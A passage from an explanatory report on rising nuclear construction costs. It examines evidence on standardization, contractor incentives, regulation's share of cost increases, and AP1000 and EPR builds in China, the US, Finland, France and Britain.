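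The effect of uniformity on cost is much less certain. In the American example, greater uniformity would have saved about 30 percent by shortening construction, but in the cost equation it also has a direct effect that raises costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel disregard this direct effect because it is not statistically significant. Including it reduces the saving to 19 percent. When they allowed each country its own time trend, the direct effect became significant and outweighed the saving from shorter construction, so greater uniformity raised costs overall. The effect of repeating a model with the same architect-engineer hardly changed in this test, which makes it the more reliable finding.

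In other estimates, a reactor 10 percent larger cost about 5 percent less per kilowatt, even after counting its longer construction time. This contradicts the Energy Information Administration's finding that the longer construction time canceled the saving. After Three Mile Island, construction times rose by about 31 percent in the United States but did not change significantly in France, which supports a role for regulation alongside customization.

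Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured innovation by each country's stock of nuclear patents, giving older patents less weight, and found that a 1 percent larger stock was associated with 1.4 percent higher costs. They think this is because most nuclear innovation aimed to improve safety. If so, freezing a design saves money partly by postponing safety improvements. But adding patents to the model nearly halved the estimated effect of construction time, so the two measures overlap and the size of each effect is uncertain.

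### Who managed construction

How much builders learned also depended on who managed the work. Cantor and Hewlett (1988), in *The economics of nuclear power*, found evidence of learning on projects that utilities managed themselves. Their earlier study for the Energy Information Administration found that costs fell with experience for these utilities but not for outside construction firms. The study got the same result when it used the architect-engineer's experience instead of the construction firm's. It did not separate experience by reactor model, which may be why it missed the effect that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found.

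The advantage of self-management came mainly from two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison, and may reflect something else about them, such as the many reactors each built. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that costs were about 23 percent lower when the utility was its own architect-engineer, but their figure includes EDF.

Outside contractors may also have learned without charging less. Zimmerman suggested that an experienced contractor could quote the same price as an inexperienced one and keep the savings as profit. A regulated utility that built its own plant had to pass the savings on to its customers. Data on what utilities paid cannot show whether their contractors failed to learn or learned and kept the savings.

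McCabe (1996), in *Principals, Agents, and the Learning Curve*, studied the relationship between utilities and their contractors in building steam-electric plants. Contractors learned less when they worked for a series of utilities, because the designs varied. Their learning also declined as costs became more uncertain in the late 1970s and 1980s. McCabe suggests that utilities may have begun to do more of the learning themselves.

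Cost-plus contracts, which contractors preferred when costs were uncertain, help explain the decline. A contractor working for a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has much more reason than one on cost-plus terms to find a quicker method and use it again. Lester and Crocker add that a cost-plus contractor can respond to a new rule by doing more work than necessary and billing the utility for it. The utility often cannot tell which work was unnecessary, because the contractor knows far more about the project.

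A utility that designs and builds its own plants avoids some of these problems and can adapt to changes without renegotiating contracts. But Lester and Crocker point out that a company that seldom orders a plant cannot easily afford to keep a specialist staff. Most American utilities were in that position, so it made sense for each to hire an outside firm that served many customers, even though the firm then had to adapt to each customer's preferences.

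Building another reactor at the same site was a more common form of repetition. The Energy Information Administration found that the only or first reactor at a site cost 41 percent more per kilowatt than later ones. Learning probably explains some of that gap. But utilities also had a financial incentive to charge the cost of shared facilities to the first reactor, so the true saving was smaller.

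### Why costs rose within the same design

The strongest evidence against the customization explanation comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues, who sorted their 107 American plants by reactor design. Four designs had more than 8 gigawatts of capacity, the level at which costs should fall under the guideline mentioned earlier. Costs rose within all four as utilities built more plants. In three, the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest. If repeating a reactor design were enough to lower costs, at least one of the four should have become cheaper.

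The result is compatible with Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's because the two studies measured different things. Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked actual costs, which reflect everything that changed from one plant to the next. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated the effect of repetition with the other influences in their model held constant. An architect-engineer that repeated a model could build a plant for 8 percent less than a newcomer would, even if the plant cost more than its previous one.

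The Energy Information Administration estimated that plants cost about 9 percent more for each year later that construction started. At that rate, starting the second plant of a model one year after the first would have canceled the 8 percent saving from repetition, and starting it two years after would have made it about 9 percent more expensive than the first. Many American repeats did not get the saving at all, because a different architect-engineer did the work.

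Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that plants with the same reactor were not identical, and that differences elsewhere in the plant may have mattered more than planners expected. Westinghouse's four-loop reactor, for example, came with three types of containment, so Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel count it as three models. Sites differed too, and a later plant often had to meet rules that had not existed when the first one started.

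Customization better explains why American costs failed to fall than why they rose. A builder who never repeats a design misses the savings that come from repetition, but that alone doesn't make the next plant more expensive. Something else had to push costs up, such as new rules, larger projects or shortages. Customization could then make the increase worse, because engineers had to redesign each plant.

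Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's own estimates imply that custom designs and lack of repetition had a limited effect. If American builders had matched the French averages for both repetition and uniformity, their reactors would have cost roughly 25 to 40 percent less. The saving would have been smaller if uniformity did not really lower costs. By comparison, average American costs nearly quadrupled in the Energy Information Administration's data. The calculation may understate the benefit of standardization if a standard design would also have discouraged regulators from changing the rules. But changes in the rules also prevented vendors from keeping a design fixed.

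### Standardization and state ownership

Ted Nordhaus raises a different objection in his Breakthrough Institute article. He accepts that a lack of standardization contributed to American costs, but argues that advocates of standardization mistake a result of state planning for a cause of low costs. The best evidence for standardization comes from France, South Korea and China, where central authorities owned the electricity system and the nuclear industry. A state that orders dozens of reactors from its own supplier can finance them cheaply, plan years ahead and keep its workforce together. Any of these could lower costs even without a standard design.

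He also thinks the contrast in designs is exaggerated. Westinghouse and General Electric supplied most American reactors, including 75 of the 99 in Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's sample, and each was developing a single basic type. France built several series, and South Korea imported nine reactors of three different designs before settling on its own. This is a good argument against the claim that the United States simply had too many reactor models, but it does not address Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's finding, which is about the same firm repeating the same model.

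*The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester, 1993) compared the operating performance of nuclear plants in the United States and France. American plants performed considerably worse because the industry used several types of light-water reactor and its many separate utilities had few sites with more than one unit.

Repetition did not require state ownership. Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison were private companies, and Nordhaus himself says that regulated private monopolies could also build reactors that were a reasonably good deal for the public over the long term. Both companies were large enough to order reactors repeatedly and keep experienced staff between projects. A smaller utility that bought one or two reactors could choose a standard design but could not give a builder a long series of orders. To copy the French approach, American utilities would have had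 to merge, buy plants jointly or let one organization build for all of them.

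## Which parts of the bill grew, and how much can be traced to rules

Size, regulation and custom designs could all have raised the cost of the same plant, and their effects are hard to separate in statistical studies of whole plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues instead took itemized costs for one type of plant, built around the Westinghouse four-loop reactor, and looked at which ones grew between 1976 and 1987.

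### Sixty-one cost accounts

The plant's costs were divided into 61 accounts, each covering a component or a service such as field supervision. An account's share of the increase is its own rise divided by the plant's:

share of account i = (cost of i in 1987 − cost of i in 1976) / (plant cost in 1987 − plant cost in 1976)

If the plant's cost rose by $1,000 per kilowatt and field supervision rose by $100, supervision accounts for 10 percent of the increase.

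The figures come from the Energy Economic Data Base, which United Engineers and Constructors compiled for the Department of Energy. The *Technical reference book for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* describes them as detailed estimates that represent American construction experience at the time. They are costs for a model plant rather than audited bills from a real one.

Nearly every cost account rose, but indirect costs made up 72 percent of the total increase. The largest contributions came from engineering and purchasing at the contractors' home offices, on-site supervision, temporary construction buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. IFP cites an estimate by the same engineering firm that labor costs grew by 18.7 percent a year from 1976 to 1988 and material costs by 7.7 percent, while inflation averaged 5.5 percent. At those rates, labor costs roughly quadrupled in real terms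 over the twelve years, and material costs rose by less than 30 percent. More than half of the labor cost was for engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

In 1988, the database's compilers blamed the spread of safety rules and codes, and the way owners and designers reacted to them. They also listed rework, designs that were not far enough ahead of construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, to which they thought all the other factors had contributed. Some of these causes are regulatory and some are failures of management.

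Another comparison from the same database suggests that the 72 percent is not a measure of regulation, although rules do create work for engineers and inspectors. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the database's model plants, both representing reactors that entered service in 1987. One reflects the median American experience and has an overnight cost of $2.53 billion. The other reflects a small group of cheaper plants and costs $1.46 billion. Indirect costs account for $791 million of the gap, or 74 percent. Both plants were subject to the same federal rules, yet the gap between them has almost the same makeup as the increase over time. A large share of indirect costs is therefore a sign of a troubled project but does not show what caused the trouble.

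Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to trace the indirect costs to parts of the plant. They assumed that each component generated indirect costs in proportion to its use of site labor, materials, factory equipment and safety-related parts. By this method, the largest contributors were the reactor system, the turbine generator and the containment building. But the method tends to assign the most indirect costs to the components that already cost the most, so it does little to explain why indirect costs grew.

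### A model of the containment building

To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one structure in detail. They chose the containment building because it is the plant's largest safety-grade structure and has a simple shape, so they could take its dimensions from published drawings. The model covers the direct cost of steel, reinforcing bars and concrete:

cost per watt = (1/Q) × Σ Vᵢ × (fᵢ·pᵢ + wᵢ/vᵢ)

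Here Q is the plant's electrical output and Vᵢ is the volume of a structure. The fraction of that volume made of a given material is fᵢ, and pᵢ is the material's price. The hourly wage is wᵢ, and vᵢ is the volume one worker installs in an hour. For example, if a wall needs 1,000 cubic meters of concrete at $200 per cubic meter, and workers earn $50 an hour and each install a quarter of a cubic meter per hour, materials and labor cost $200,000 each. If workers install half as much per hour, the labor cost doubles and the wall costs 50 percent more, although its design, the price of concrete and the wage have not changed.

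Dividing an increase is harder when two variables change together. If the wall's volume also doubles, its labor cost rises from $200,000 to $800,000. Either change alone would have added $200,000, and the remaining $200,000 arises only because both happened. The model divides the whole increase using logarithms:

contribution of a variable = (C₂ − C₁) × ln(r) / ln(C₂/C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the old and new costs, and r is the factor by which that variable alone would have multiplied the cost. In the example r is 2 for both changes, so each accounts for $300,000.

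Between 1976 and 1987 the design of the building stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because crews worked more slowly. Steel installed per hour fell by 40 percent and concrete by 50 percent. The slower steelwork added more to the cost than the slower concrete work because steelworkers earned more.

After 1987 the main cause of the increase was a new design, the Westinghouse AP1000. In older buildings a thin steel liner and a concrete wall carried loads together. The AP1000 separates them so that air can flow between them and cool the steel after an accident without pumps or operators. Each layer therefore has to stand on its own, and by 2017 the steel shell was five times as thick as in 1987. The added thickness was the largest single contributor to the increase, at 70 percent. Cheaper steel and faster work on the shell saved some money, but crews would have had to install steel and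 reinforcing bars ten times as fast to keep the cost from rising.

### Slower work on nuclear sites

American construction in general also became less productive. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that material installed per hour fell by about 14 percent across the industry, and five to six times as fast on nuclear sites. Even if the whole 14 percent decline happened between 1976 and 1987, it would explain only 20 to 30 percent of the decline in productivity on nuclear sites.

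In the 1980 survey, craft workers lost 2.6 hours a week waiting for inspections, only about 9 percent of their total lost time. Rules may have caused some of the other losses too.

Productivity had not recovered when American companies started building reactors again. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned in 2017, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry cost guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The AP1000 was supposed to reduce site work by using prefabricated steel modules that crews fill with concrete. But after lifting a module into place, crews still had to weld it and install pipes and cables, and the modules needed extra quality checks.

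### What the 30 percent covers

Using their model, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost to research and design, and about 70 percent to changes in how crews worked on site. About 30 of those 70 percentage points came from "process interference, safety", meaning disruption by NRC inspectors and other safety staff. Most of the rest came from "worsening despite doing", their term for performance declining because problems such as low morale outweighed the benefits of practice.

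This second 30 percent is the one that people quote as regulation's share of rising nuclear costs. IFP, for example, writes that increased regulation caused at least 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988. But the estimate covers only the direct costs of one building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, and it runs from 1976 to 2017. About 80 percent of the increase in those direct costs came after 1987, when the United States built very few reactors. The building's direct cost a little more than doubled over the whole period, so it probably rose by only 20 to 25 percent between 1976 and 1987, when the cost of whole plants was climbing fastest. The estimate also leaves out indirect costs, which caused most of the increase in the cost of a plant. It is not comparable with the much higher 1980 estimate for whole plants, and it does not show that regulation mattered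 less in later years.

Eash-Gates and colleagues argue that the building still provides some evidence about other structures that crews build on site, because civil works make up 30 to 50 percent of a plant's cost. That is reasonable for the effects of slow work and thicker walls, but the building is a weaker basis for estimating how much rules added to the cost of turbines or home-office engineering.

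Even for this one building, 30 percent may be too low. After Three Mile Island, NRC rules required more documentation, and companies set up quality-assurance programs to comply. Eash-Gates and colleagues count the resulting slowdown under research and design, so it falls outside the 30 percent. They also put the AP1000's new dimensions there, although safety was one of the reasons for them. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the design, the NRC made the company strengthen the building to withstand an aircraft strike. The low morale that the researchers count separately may have been partly a reaction to changing rules. Ted Nordhaus argues in his Breakthrough Institute article that the real costs of regulation are "literally embedded in the designs of reactors themselves", and the researchers' method would mostly classify those costs as design.

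There are also reasons to think the figure is too high. The researchers divided the slowdown from 1976 to 1987 among research and design, safety interference and worsening despite doing, based on their reading of patents, journal articles and site histories. An even split would give each category a third, close to the published share for safety interference, so the figure may partly reflect the number of categories. None of the three categories separates out the general decline in construction productivity, which would have slowed nuclear crews under any rules. In the craft survey, inspections accounted for a much smaller share of the lost hours.

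The researchers, who were more cautious than many people who quote them, saw changing safety rules as only one of many factors, according to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*. Jessika Trancik, who led the work, said the wider problem was that plants were not designed to cope with changing conditions during construction.

### Booking the same dollars three ways

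Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the same added cost can have several causes. Suppose a plant is two-thirds complete when the regulator orders a wider gap between two sets of safety cables, so that one fire cannot destroy both. The change costs $25 million. A better manager would have had other work ready for the crews and kept the project on schedule. A roomier design would have left space for the new cable route. The table shows how much each would have saved.

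| Cost of the rule change | Amount | Saved by better management | Saved by a roomier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drawings and safety analysis | $4 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Removing and reinstalling cables | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Crews waiting for work | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Interest during the delay | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $25 million | $15 million | $23 million |

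Without the rule, the owner would have saved the full $25 million, so it is correct to say that regulation caused 100 percent of the cost. It is also correct to say that bad management caused 60 percent and that an inflexible design caused 92 percent. These shares add up to 252 percent because most of the dollars are counted more than once. A breakdown that adds up to 100 percent has to divide the shared dollars by some convention, and another convention would give different shares. The plant's accounts wouldn't show the correct division either, because they would list the drawings under engineering and the waiting under labor, with no entry for regulation.

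### Dividing overruns among the parties

Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the extra cost among equipment suppliers, construction subcontractors, the design and management team, lenders and the regulator. They started from the $1.3 billion gap, including interest, between the two model plants for 1987, and attributed 22.2 percent of it to the regulator.

That share depends heavily on their assumptions. Based on reports from Vogtle, they assumed that crews at the median plant were 75 percent as productive as those at the better one, and they blamed late equipment for delays they could not otherwise explain. They then increased the amount of rework in the model until the modeled cost matched the median plant's. They attributed some of this rework to inexperienced designers and builders, using assumed levels of skill, and the rest to designs that were incomplete when construction began.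 They held the regulator responsible for all the rework from incomplete designs because the NRC often ordered design changes in that period, though they acknowledge that the design team was probably responsible for some of it.

In an earlier version, which modeled a series of new plants similar to the AP1000, Forsyth and colleagues attributed the cost of design changes during construction to the design and management team. They left out the regulator for lack of data. The two versions model different plants, but the regulator's share rose from zero to 22 percent partly because they later attributed the same kind of rework to the regulator. The 22 percent is a share of the cost difference between a median plant and a good one in the same year, so it excludes any cost that the rules added equally to both.

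The share attributable to late equipment is also uncertain. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 9.4 of the median plant's 26 extra months to it. Stewart (2022), in a case study of Vogtle, found that design changes and human error caused most of the modeled delay and that supply problems had a small effect.

The study is more useful for distinguishing who causes an overrun from who is paid for it. If a reactor vendor makes an error in a drawing, the owner pays the vendor to correct it, the equipment supplier for idle factory time, the subcontractors for waiting and the lenders for extra interest. The regulator receives none of this money, so a record of payments never shows any overruns it causes. In one modeled project, equipment suppliers caused about $540 million of overruns but charged the owner for about $950 million.

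The type of contract determines who suffers from the mismatch. Under a fixed-price contract, judging those suppliers by what they charged instead of the costs they caused would cut their profit by $446 million, giving them a strong reason to sue. Under a cost-plus contract, they would earn $36 million more because their fee is a percentage of their spending. Cost-plus contracts therefore remove much of the reason for contractors to sue one another, but not the incentive to overspend. Forsyth and colleagues recommend that owners supervise projects closely under either type of contract, or that a single company do most of the work.

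Disputes of this kind began early at Vogtle. The contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, claiming the owners had given them incorrect information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest. The two sides also had an $800 million dispute over delays in getting regulatory approvals, and could not agree on who should pay even though they had far better records than any outside researcher.

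### Pricing individual requirements

It is easier to estimate the cost of one feature that a rule requires than to divide up a whole plant's cost increase. *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (Heikkilä, 2025) uses a cost model from MIT to compare two Korean designs, the APR1400 and the smaller APR1000, which its designers adapted to European requirements. The APR1000's second containment building costs $156 million, and its core catcher, a structure under the reactor that would hold molten fuel, costs $71 million. Together they make up about 5 percent of the plant's direct cost. At Hinkley Point C in Britain, a requirement for both analog and digital control systems added about $330 million, or 3 percent of the direct cost of two reactors.

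The APR1000 costs $10,400 per kilowatt and the APR1400 costs $7,300. Based on Heikkilä's figures, the two European features explain perhaps a sixth of this difference, though she concludes that they explain a significant part. The features cost $227 per kilowatt directly and perhaps $500 with a proportional share of indirect costs. The two plants cost almost the same in total, but the APR1000 produces about 30 percent less power, and several of its other buildings are larger.

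These estimates cover the part of regulation that Eash-Gates and colleagues largely count as design, but not all the disruption a new feature can cause. The core catcher takes ten months to build in Heikkilä's basic schedule. When she allows for the usual risks of delay on a first plant, the median rises to 20 months, and work on the containment building may have to wait until the core catcher is finished.

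## What happened when the same reactor types were built in different countries

If large units were enough to make reactors more expensive over time, costs should have risen wherever utilities kept building large reactors. China is the best recent test because it kept building after most countries stopped in the 1990s. It went from about ten reactors in 2005 to 58 in 2024, most with a capacity of around 1,000 megawatts.

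### China's costs

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, collected construction costs for Chinese plants from public sources and compared them with American and French ones. From the 1960s to the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. (The authors' online summary dates the fall slightly later, from 2000 onwards.)

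Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to Chinese manufacturing. Until about 2005, China imported reactors while its own firms did the civil engineering and learned to make the simpler parts. Over the next five years, those firms began making safety-critical equipment, and China started building about 30 reactors of two domestic types. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, China adopted foreign and domestic designs with more safety features. Some Chinese-made parts, such as ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. The state also provided cheap loans, stable electricity prices, steady rules and central coordination of reactor designs.

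Plants with more domestic content cost less, but this does not prove that local manufacturing made them cheaper. Companies calculate domestic content from the value of their contracts, so when an imported pump goes over budget, the plant's cost rises and its domestic share falls. Plants with a lot of foreign equipment were also often the first of their design in China, which may have raised their cost. Any saving from replacing imports would end once they were all replaced. If imports made up 60 percent of a plant's cost and Chinese substitutes cost half as much, replacing them all would cut the total by 30 percent.

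China's construction costs have stayed level over the past two decades. Over that period it went from ten reactors to 58, about two and a half doublings, so its learning rate was close to zero. That is far better than the American rate of −115 percent, but a learning curve predicts a steady fall in cost. In a talk at Harvard, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu also reported very little learning from experience. For one of the two main domestic reactor types, experience had no significant effect on cost. The other type did become cheaper, but rising domestic content and the practice of building four or six units on one site could explain that. As construction firms gained experience, they got faster at structural work but slower at installing equipment, which differed between models and became more complex. Extra safety features in the newer designs may have hidden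 some improvement.

No independent auditor has checked the Chinese costs. Liu took each plant's total investment from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, and subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 percent. If the true rate was 7 percent, the overnight cost of a five-year project would be about 10 percent lower, so this assumption could not have halved the costs.

The best outside check on the Chinese cost figures is the Taishan plant, because EDF owns 30 percent of it. Liu puts its cost at 85 billion yuan against a budget of 50 billion, an overrun of 70 percent. (The transcript gives both figures in dollars, evidently by mistake.) *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the French audit court, puts the overrun at 60 percent, which is reasonably close. The clearest error in the comparison is in the French data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their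 published chart showed Flamanville 3 at $4 per watt, when the court's later figure was above $10. The mistake made the French record look better than it was but does not affect the Chinese trend.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea also began with imported reactors and gradually replaced foreign suppliers with its own. Its construction costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008, while its reactors grew from about 600 to 1,000 megawatts, according to the disputed seven-country data that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus published in 2016. If those figures are right, they are strong evidence that bigger reactors need not cost more. But the figures came from the national utility, and Liu, who does not read Korean, said he could not verify them. Shirvan (2024) writes in *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* that the South Korean government has taken on massive debt to finance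 its nuclear program, so the prices it offers abroad may not cover the full cost.

In the same data, Japanese costs rose during the 1970s and then stayed roughly level. Japanese builders remained fast even with very large units. In the 1990s they finished two reactors of about 1,350 megawatts at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years each. Liu points out that Japan, South Korea and China all had centralized, supportive policies for a long time but somewhat different results. He did not have enough data to explain the differences.

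A wider comparison, presented by the policy analyst Pielke, uses costs compiled by the campaign group Britain Remade for 49 plants, 39 of them completed since 2000. The costs range from about $2,000 to $13,600 per kilowatt. Among plants finished since 2000, the average is lowest in South Korea, India, China and Japan, and highest in Britain and the United States. The evidence is generally weaker where reported costs are lower. State regulators in Georgia monitored the spending at Vogtle for years and French auditors examined Flamanville, while the Chinese and South Korean figures come largely from the companies and governments that built the plants. Errors in those figures could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a sixfold range.

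### The AP1000 and the EPR

Comparing countries that built the same reactor removes most of the differences in size and design. Two recent designs, the Westinghouse AP1000 (about 1,100 megawatts) and the Franco-German EPR (about 1,650 megawatts), have each been built in more than one country.

The table below gives each plant's planned cost and its final or latest cost. The AP1000 figures come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Department of Energy. The Taishan costs come from Liu, and those for Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France come from the audit court. The latest figure for Hinkley Point C in Britain is the £35 billion that EDF announced in February 2026, as reported in BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). The cost per kilowatt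 is each total divided by the plant's net capacity.

| Plant | Planned cost per kW | Final or latest cost per kW | What the cost covers | Planned years | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AP1000** | | | | | |
| Sanmen 1–2, China | 14,000 yuan | 21,600 yuan | Total investment, prices of the time | 4.5 | 9 |
| Haiyang 1–2, China | Not published | Not published | – | 5 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3–4, US | $6,400 | $15,900 | Project total, mixed-year prices | 4 | 10 |
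| V.C. Summer 2–3, US | $4,500 | $10,900 (forecast when abandoned) | Project total, price year not stated | 4–5 | Abandoned after 4 |
| **EPR** | | | | | |
| Taishan 1–2, China | 15,100 yuan | 25,600 yuan | Total investment, prices of the time | 4 | 9 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | €1,400 | €6,000 | Builders' costs without financing, prices of the time | 5 | 18 |
| Flamanville 3, France | €2,000 | €8,100 | Construction without financing, 2015 prices | 4.5 | 17 |
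| Hinkley Point C, UK | £5,500 | £10,700 (forecast) | Construction without financing, 2015 prices | 7 | 11–12 (forecast) |

The rows are not directly comparable, because some totals include interest and others leave out the owner's costs. For Flamanville, EDF's published construction cost is €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, or €8,100 per kilowatt. Adding the owner's costs and provisions brings the overnight cost to about €9,600 per kilowatt. The court's estimate of the full cost, including interest, is €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, or about €14,500 per kilowatt.

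### Similar delays, very different costs

The four Chinese AP1000s took almost as long to build as the two at Vogtle, and all six took about twice as long as planned, or longer. But Vogtle cost about five times as much per kilowatt as Sanmen in China. In 2024 dollars, Sanmen's overnight cost was about $3,000 per kilowatt, based on Spangler and colleagues' estimate ($2,440 in 2018 dollars), and Vogtle's was $15,000, according to Shirvan ($11,000 before adjusting for inflation). The two plants' construction times differed by little more than a year.

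Neither size nor a difference in delay can explain a fivefold difference in cost between reactors of the same size. The AP1000 comparison shows that a large, complex reactor does not have to be as expensive as Vogtle. It doesn't rule out negative learning, because a country could build cheaply and still see its costs rise with each plant. Chinese costs stayed level during two decades of building, which is better evidence that escalation is not inevitable.

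Lower wages must explain much of the gap. If labor made up 60 percent of Vogtle's overnight cost and Chinese workers earned a fifth as much for the same hours, paying Chinese wages would cut the cost from $15,000 to about $7,800 per kilowatt. That is still more than twice Sanmen's cost. Something else would have to explain the rest, such as cheaper materials, cheaper equipment or less rework.

Exports of a Chinese reactor also suggest that low wages alone don't make reactors cheap to build. According to Liu, China's own HPR design costs about $2 per watt in China and about twice that in Pakistan, where wages are even lower. Part of the difference may be the exporter's profit, but a builder working abroad also loses the suppliers and experienced crews it has at home.

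Chinese firms had been building reactors continuously, while the American projects were the first new ones in decades. Spangler and colleagues therefore separate the problems of building a new design from those of building anything nuclear after a long gap. At Vogtle, the problems caused by the gap included training engineers and craft workers and setting up factories for the large steel modules. The Vogtle Monitoring Group (2023), consultants to the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, also criticized imprudent management and deficient planning.

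Financing widened the gap. Chinese state-owned companies borrowed at 3 to 4 percent. Shirvan estimates that financing added about $3,500 per kilowatt at Vogtle, even after federal loan guarantees and early payments from customers reduced the expense. That is more than Sanmen's entire overnight cost.

V.C. Summer, built by different owners in a neighboring state, ran into much the same trouble as Vogtle. Its owners had spent more than $9 billion by 2017, when Westinghouse went bankrupt and the forecast total reached $24 billion, and they then abandoned the project. Vogtle's problems were therefore not peculiar to one utility. But the two projects shared a vendor, a regulator and many suppliers, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence about building AP1000s in America.

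### An unfinished design and a late rule

The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006, but Westinghouse still hadn't finished the detailed design that builders need in June 2009, according to the investment firm Nucleation Capital. Crews had poured the first concrete at Sanmen two months earlier.

The design still had gaps when American construction began in 2013. Builders at Vogtle and V.C. Summer issued thousands of field change notices. The engineering firm Bechtel audited V.C. Summer and found that "the issued design is often not constructible." Vogtle's owner had to ask the NRC to amend its combined license before making many of these field changes. Spangler and colleagues counted 187 such requests between 2012 and 2022, spread over almost the whole construction period.

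Westinghouse also had to strengthen the shield building, the outer structure around the steel containment, to meet the NRC's 2009 rule on aircraft strikes. The NRC approved the final design in 2011. The first four Chinese units kept the original design, so the American and Chinese plants differed slightly because of the NRC's rule.

The rule came after the NRC had certified the design but before the main construction work at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, so crews did not have to tear out finished walls, as crews often did in the 1970s. The rule did harm by reopening the certified design and giving builders an unfamiliar structure to make. No estimate of the full cost has been published. Shirvan expects the next AP1000 to save $700 per kilowatt through on-time deliveries and less rework, including on the shield building. That saving is under 5 percent of Vogtle's overnight cost and excludes the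 cost of the extra materials and the redesign.

Shirvan also estimates that Vogtle could have cost $1,600 less per kilowatt without the license amendments, $1,500 less with experienced staff and $1,000 less with a complete design. Even without the amendments and the incomplete design, Vogtle would have cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, four times as much as Sanmen.

These figures are too rough to settle how much regulation contributed. Shirvan got the $1,600 by assuming that license amendments caused most of the lost productivity. But many amendments were needed only because the design was incomplete, so the two categories overlap, as they did with the cable change in the earlier example. His list of delays adds up to 112 months, yet he expects the next project to be only 50 months shorter, because fixing one delay often exposes another that was running at the same time.

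### The EPR in four countries

The EPR was difficult to build everywhere. In *La filière EPR* (2022), a presentation of its findings, the Cour des comptes lists Franco-German cooperation as a source of complexity and says the government failed to settle a rivalry between EDF and the reactor maker Areva. Even Taishan, with cheap finance and experienced crews, entered service five years late.

Taishan took about nine years to build, and the European plants, Olkiluoto and Flamanville, took almost twice as long. Greenpeace France's *Coût du « nouveau nucléaire »* (2024), a campaign document that cites EDF and the court, puts each Taishan reactor at €6.15 billion, or about €3,700 per kilowatt. Allowing for inflation, Flamanville's full cost was roughly three to four times that. Unlike with the AP1000, slow construction can explain some of this gap, because engineers, managers and lenders have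 to be paid for an extra eight years.

Flamanville was the first reactor France had started building in more than a decade. EDF raised its cost estimate nine times between 2008 and 2022. The court blamed unrealistic initial estimates, EDF's poor monitoring of the project, and the industry's loss of technical skills and quality standards. It also said that technical and regulatory standards for EPRs had changed too often in recent years. At Olkiluoto, Areva and its partner Siemens had agreed to deliver a finished plant, so they bore most of the overrun, which contributed to Areva's breakup.

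Hinkley Point C is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that repetition cuts costs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that construction began in December 2018, after EDF had spent 11 years building the same type of reactor at Flamanville. At the project's reference exchange rate, the latest cost estimate is about €13,200 per kilowatt in 2015 prices. That is about 40 to 60 percent more than Flamanville, depending on how much of the owner's spending is included in the Flamanville figure.

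The court attributes the increase at Hinkley to the pandemic, changes made for the British regulator, larger quantities of reinforcing steel, slower electrical and mechanical work, and lower productivity after Brexit. Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* reports that electrical and mechanical work also caused the latest 12-month delay. EDF had an experienced design team, but it was working with a new regulator, and Britain had not started a reactor since the 1980s. Regulation played a part, but the court does not say how much of the increase it caused.

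The first units of both designs ran far behind schedule in every country. Supporters of the size argument can fairly say this suggests that large, complex reactors are hard to build the first time, even under good conditions. But China later built the CAP1400, a 1,500-megawatt reactor derived from the AP1000, and connected it to the grid in just over five years. It was larger than the AP1000s that had taken nine years, so the earlier delays had more to do with an unfamiliar design and immature suppliers than with size. The CAP1400's final cost is not public, so this comparison covers only construction time.

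### Is China's regulator lax?

A weak regulator might explain some of China's low costs. The best documented regulatory difference is that the Chinese authorities did not apply the aircraft rule to Sanmen and Haiyang. Outsiders also find it hard to learn what happens inside Chinese plants. In July 2021 Taishan 1 shut down for a year because of damage to its fuel cladding, the metal tubes that hold the uranium. The audit court reports that the board of EDF, which owns part of the plant, discussed how hard it was to get information about incidents there. French safety experts also complained that confidentiality clauses in some countries kept them from seeing raw data on EPRs.

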